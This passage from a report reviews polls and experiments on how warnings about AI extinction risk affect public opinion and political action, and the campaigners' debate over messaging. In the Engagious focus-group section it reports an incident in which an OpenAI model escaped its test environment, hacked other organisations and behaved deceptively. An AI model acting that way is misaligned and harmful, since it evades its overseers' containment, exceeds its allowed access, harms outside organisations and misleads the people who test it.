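| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether each issue is among the most important for their vote | 35% | 64% |

The first row comes from Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which covered 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts, and the second from EconoTimes. AI's 1% is weak evidence of resignation, because when voters can name only one issue, most of them choose the economy or another long-standing concern, and every other issue gets a tiny share. War with Iran got only 2%, and few people would conclude from this that Americans were resigned or indifferent to it. The 35% is more informative. A few weeks before the midterm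 elections, about a third of adults considered AI important to their vote, well below the 85% for the economy and 69% for health care.

Voters give AI risk low priority, and this affects policy whatever the reason. A politician who blocks a popular safety law will lose few votes if the law's supporters are choosing between candidates based on the cost of living.

### From opinion to political action

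None of these polls counted the letters people sent, the donations they made or the petitions they signed. The closest evidence on whether worry about AI makes people more or less politically active comes from research on jobs.

Granulo and colleagues (2026) linked the view that AI replaces human workers to lower political engagement. Such a link doesn't by itself show which causes the other. People who expect technology to make them redundant soon may decide that politics has nothing to offer them, but people who already take little interest in politics may also be more likely to think that ordinary workers will lose out.

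A 2026 experiment in several countries makes the first explanation more plausible. Political messages about AI and jobs shifted people's preferences but made them less inclined to take political action. The resignation theory predicts this combination, but an opinion poll taken after the same messages would have recorded only the change in preferences.

This finding could mean that people thought job losses were unstoppable, but a message can also demobilise people by making every party look unprepared, and many Americans already trust neither party on AI. The result also might not hold for fears of extinction. Someone who fears losing a job to AI can retrain or save money, and may do that instead of engaging in politics. People who fear human extinction have only collective remedies, which could make them more willing than worried workers to campaign for a law, or quicker to despair if they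 think it will never pass.

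## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have given people articles, headlines and talks about AI catastrophe and measured their opinions afterwards, to test whether particular messages frighten people or change their support for safety rules. A poll can't test this, even if it shows that frightened people want such rules. Some of these researchers also campaign on AI risk, so they have a stake in which messages work.

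### Fear, hope and support for rules

Johanna Roniger ran an early experiment of this kind for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The experiment probably dates from 2023 or 2024, because Roniger copied some questions from 2023 polls and readers of the online summary were discussing a US presidential election.

Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

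| Outcome | Most effective article | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of extinction | Fear | The mixed article came next, then hope |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Hope | All three articles beat the control group, but chance could explain the differences between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear | People who felt hopeful were less supportive |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Hope and fear | The effects were small |

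Of the people who read the fear article, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low.

The question about regulation described an agency that would approve AI systems much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Roniger thinks the hope article did well on this question partly because its readers had more faith that regulation would work and partly because they found the article more credible. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. In the model *p* × *e* × *V*, the fear article mainly raised *p*, the risk people expect, while the hope article seems to have raised *e* more, the share of that risk they think a rule would remove.

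Hope may have done less to build support for the pause because people who have just read that researchers are making good progress may see less need to stop. If so, campaigners have to match the message to the measure, since the same article could increase support for a regulator but reduce it for a pause.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effects. Roniger randomly assigned the articles, but not participants' feelings or their belief that regulation works, so people who already liked regulation may have rated it as more effective. The study also used only one article for each tone, and one may have been better written. Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that choosing the right statistical analysis was difficult. Lightspeed Grants, a programme for projects on humanity's long-term future, helped pay for the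 participants.

Later researchers have tested other frightening material about AI, but do not seem to have repeated the comparison between fear and hope.

### Losing confidence in safety tests

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinion of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single reading session could change people's opinions, they also gave 100 Americans a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures to reduce the risks.

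The 97 people who passed a reading test became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results would be ten times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for opinions of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people became more worried about humans losing control of AI.

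The loss of confidence in testing is the more worrying result for supporters of audits, because auditors rely on tests. It suggests that a doom message could raise *p* while lowering *e*. But Hou and colleagues did not ask about any policy, and a reader who no longer trusts today's tests might want stricter ones.

The questionnaire may also have caused some of the fall. Participants answered one set of questions about testing before reading the packet and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have led to gloomier answers. Another 718 people answered the same two sets before and after reading neutral descriptions of AI. Hou and colleagues could have corrected for the change in questions by subtracting this group's change in answers, but they analysed only the doomsday group. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

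### A talk that predicted extinction

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions at the end.

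*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up one answer category, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

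Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to change their minds:

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The last row represents only two people who lowered their estimates, so it is at most weak evidence that experts found the counterarguments persuasive.

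The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%. If hearing that extinction was likely had made this audience fatalistic, we would expect their support for reducing the risk to have fallen.

But the audience was far from typical. These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and their median estimate beforehand was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who find the subject unbearable, and might have given up after hearing such a talk, probably stayed home. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the average change in opinion was smaller than reported.

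There was also no control group. People may have given higher estimates because they had just spent an hour in a room where others seemed alarmed, or because they wanted to be polite to the speaker. A better experiment would randomly assign volunteers to this talk or to one on an unrelated subject such as black holes, and survey both audiences again a month later. Soares had a stake in the result, as the speaker and the head of an organisation that campaigns for a halt.

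Kestin and Soares measured *p* by asking about the risk from unimpeded development. They did not ask about the risk under a halt, so the survey does not show whether the talk changed *e*.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. For example, Lennard (2026) writes in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse or redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

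Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news headlines about AI affect readers in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

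If the distraction theory were right, people who saw the extinction headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much higher or lower their ratings were:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
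| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. The one result that fits the distraction theory, −0.42, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. These results are good evidence that extinction stories do not make readers much less worried about present harms.

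This result does not fully answer Lennard's argument. Participants can rate both dangers highly, but a legislature has limited time, and debating extinction leaves less of it for data centres. To test for this effect, researchers would have to study how politicians and journalists divide their time.

Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This probably reflects the limits of a ten-point scale rather than a surprisingly low *V* for extinction. Somebody who gives widespread misinformation an 8 has only two points left to show that human extinction would be worse.

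Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich and have no obvious stake in the results. Their article focuses on the ratings, but they also measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to political action than a rating is.

### Whose warnings people believe

Campaigners often quote the heads of AI companies, who seem persuasive because they are warning about their own products. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that these warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Readers who suspect a sales pitch have a reason to ignore the warnings.

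In July 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious ran dial tests with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

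In a second round in August, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

Participants in the first round supported all six policies described to them, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Advocates of these policies could therefore win support without first persuading people that AI might kill everyone.

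People mostly doubted that the rules would work. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. These are doubts about particular rules rather than fatalism, and better enforcement or a treaty might overcome them.

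The results call for caution. Engagious does not report the number of participants, their scores or who paid for the research. The researchers did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and they changed more than the incident between rounds. For instance, they replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. News coverage of AI between the rounds could also have affected the results. A randomised experiment could settle the matter by changing only whether the script cited the executives or the incident.

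### Which harms make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should start with jobs and children rather than extinction. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

One study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, by choosing the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs was the highest-scoring topic, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, although it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

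The method is good at ranking messages because participants cannot call all of them compelling, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a message works. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 10% after reading about extinction, 11% after reading about children and 12% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would rank last even though it doubled the number of signatures. A message that made people less likely to sign could also rank last, so the test does not show that extinction messages make people give up.

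Much of the paper's argument goes beyond what it tested. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unrelated to their own experience, but they admit that they lack direct experimental evidence that these theories apply to AI. They also argue that public anger about everyday harms could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws, which would help prevent a catastrophe. They call this plausible, but accept that a campaign might achieve only age restrictions or symbolic bans.

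Their own focus groups give reason for caution about jobs, the theme that ranked first. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits the experiment in which political messages about AI and jobs made people less inclined to take political action.

Two of the paper's four authors, including Trippenbach, work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They openly want public pressure for AI regulation. They have a stake in the strategy they recommend, but wanting regulation is not an obvious reason to prefer one theme over another.

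*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, describes a British experiment in which reading about extinction also motivated people the least. Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, ran the preregistered experiment in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are probably relative to the top harm, since it scored exactly 100, so the 14 does not mean that only 14% of people were willing to act.

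More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post does not compare the number of signatures for each harm, which would be the best test of whether extinction messages reduce political action. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, so a frightening message might also need to make people angry at someone.

In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 to test messages that might mobilise people on the issue. It therefore had an interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious interest in finding that messages about extinction work poorly.

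The British and American results both suggest that campaigners should emphasize something other than extinction, but they differ on what. Jobs did much better in the American test, perhaps because it did not include environmental harms. The difference may also come from differences between the countries or the methods, since the Americans chose between short messages while the British participants each spent time reading about a harm.

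The founder finds the same pattern outside experiments. In London in February 2026, about 300 people attended what was then the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Over the same period, a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. However, marching takes far more effort than signing. The people who signed could also see exactly what they were trying to stop and had a realistic chance of stopping it, so their *e* was high. That might explain their enthusiasm just as well as the topic does.

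Most of these studies measured opinions or intentions, and behaviour may not follow from them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued with participants about various issues in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, including signing real petitions, but there was no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. If articles work the same way, the article in Roniger's experiment that won the most support for regulation might not be the one that would prompt the most letters to Congress.

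### Blunt warnings or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about how to use such results. MIRI wants people to say plainly that extinction is likely, because it seeks support for the worldwide shutdown that Duleba describes. Others want to start with harms that people already recognise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

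Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four objections to leading with jobs or other secondary issues:

1. It is dishonest to hide your main concern, and people tend to notice.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because many officials respond well to frank conversations about superintelligence.
3. The solutions are different. A law against deepfakes will not stop a company from building superhuman AI.
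4. There may not be enough time to introduce people to the subject gradually.

The second objection is partly about evidence. Soares describes a dinner at which guests who worried about AI spoke cautiously about terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares adds that of about seven national security professionals approached about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, five gave it strong praise and a sixth gave a qualified endorsement. He acknowledges that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

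These anecdotes are compatible with the message tests, in which extinction came last. An official who has spent hours reading about AI may want a serious conversation about extinction, while somebody who sees one sentence on a screen may find a message about jobs more compelling. Blunt warnings could therefore work better than other messages in private meetings but worse in adverts.

The two sides also disagree about why California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. One person who helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been weaker. Soares thought it should have been much more explicit about extinction, because politicians treated it as an ordinary burden on a new industry. He says the veto doesn't show who was right, because either view could explain it.

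The strength of the third objection depends on which policy the campaigner wants. People who join a campaign because of water bills or children's chatbots may support audits and incident reporting, which could also reduce the risk of extinction. They have less reason to support a worldwide halt, MIRI's main demand, especially if they use AI at work and think it is safe. Campaigning on everyday harms is therefore a more promising way to build support for safety standards than for a halt.

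The objection about honesty remains even if everyday messages are more effective. A doctor who thinks a mole is probably cancerous might persuade a vain patient to have it removed by telling him only that it looks ugly. That could be true, but the patient would misunderstand why the doctor was insistent and might skip his follow-up appointments. Similarly, a campaigner who expects extinction but talks only about jobs gives supporters a mistaken idea of the campaign's purpose. If they find out later, they may feel used.

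Campaigners can start with jobs without misleading anyone about their beliefs on extinction, as long as they go on to discuss those beliefs. The Engagious script moved from present problems to the real incident and then to catastrophe, all in one session. The founder wants messages to stop opening with extinction, and sees everyday harms as a way to lead people to a fuller picture. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can mention extinction without making people care less about everyday harms.

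Honesty also limits how blunt campaigners can be. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would mislead people by announcing that everyone will die, even if that won more signatures. Soares can say it sincerely, but other campaigners would have to say what they believe.

None of these experiments tests Soares's claim that audiences can tell when somebody is hiding a larger worry. Researchers could test it by having campaigners who expect extinction record two talks, one about extinction and one only about jobs, and asking viewers how honest each speaker seemed. They could then reveal what the speakers believed and see whether viewers' support for a safety rule fell.

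MIRI launched a public campaign about extinction in November 2026, with a video that it planned to show in cinemas. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill people. rcc thinks the video can therefore persuade viewers only that extinction is bad, which they already believe. In the model's terms, the video addresses *V* but not *p* or *e*. Another commenter replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could kill everyone, so a reminder might be enough. The two commenters disagree about what the audience already believes. MIRI could investigate this by showing the video to a random half of a sample and then surveying the whole sample.

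### One warning written four ways

Campaigners who decide to mention extinction still have to decide how certain to sound and whether to include a remedy. The same warning can take four forms:

| | No remedy | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | "Superhuman AI will kill everyone." | "Superhuman AI will kill everyone unless governments halt its development." |
| Uncertain | "Superhuman AI might kill everyone." | "Superhuman AI might kill everyone unless governments halt its development." |

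Roniger came closest to testing the effect of adding a remedy to an uncertain warning. The fear and mixed articles both described a catastrophe as possible, but only the mixed article then described efforts to prevent it. The fear article raised perceived risk more, but their effects on support for regulation did not differ reliably. The comparison is rough because the mixed article also had a more hopeful tone and may have devoted less space to the dangers.

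None of these studies compares a certain warning about AI with an uncertain one. Menon and Zhang varied the date by which AI might replace workers, but how soon people expect something is separate from how certain they are that it will happen. Soares's talk at Harvard resembled the certain warning with a remedy, but nobody was randomly assigned to hear a more cautious version.

The missing comparison matters because the remedy may have more effect when the danger sounds certain. Witte's model predicts this, since people who are more afraid have a greater need for a way to control the danger. The word "might" also lets readers hope that everything will turn out well without a halt, but "will" leaves them no hope unless the message includes a remedy.

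Some readers may take even the bleakest of the four versions as conditional, so a test of fatalism would need a fifth, such as "Superhuman AI will kill everyone, and nothing can stop it." Researchers can vary beliefs about control this way, as Kane and Perry did by telling some people that God controlled the Earth's future and others that humans did. Researchers who used the fifth version would need to tell participants afterwards that the claim was invented.

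After reading one version, participants could estimate the risk of extinction with and without a halt, say whether they supported one, and choose whether to sign a real petition. If 25% signed after one version and 30% after another, researchers would need about 1,250 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Roniger's experiment had about 300 per group. Researchers would need about 10,000 people across the four versions to detect whether adding a remedy changes the signing rate by 5 percentage points more when the warning presents extinction as certain than when it presents it as uncertain. That is a large sample, but Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their experiment.
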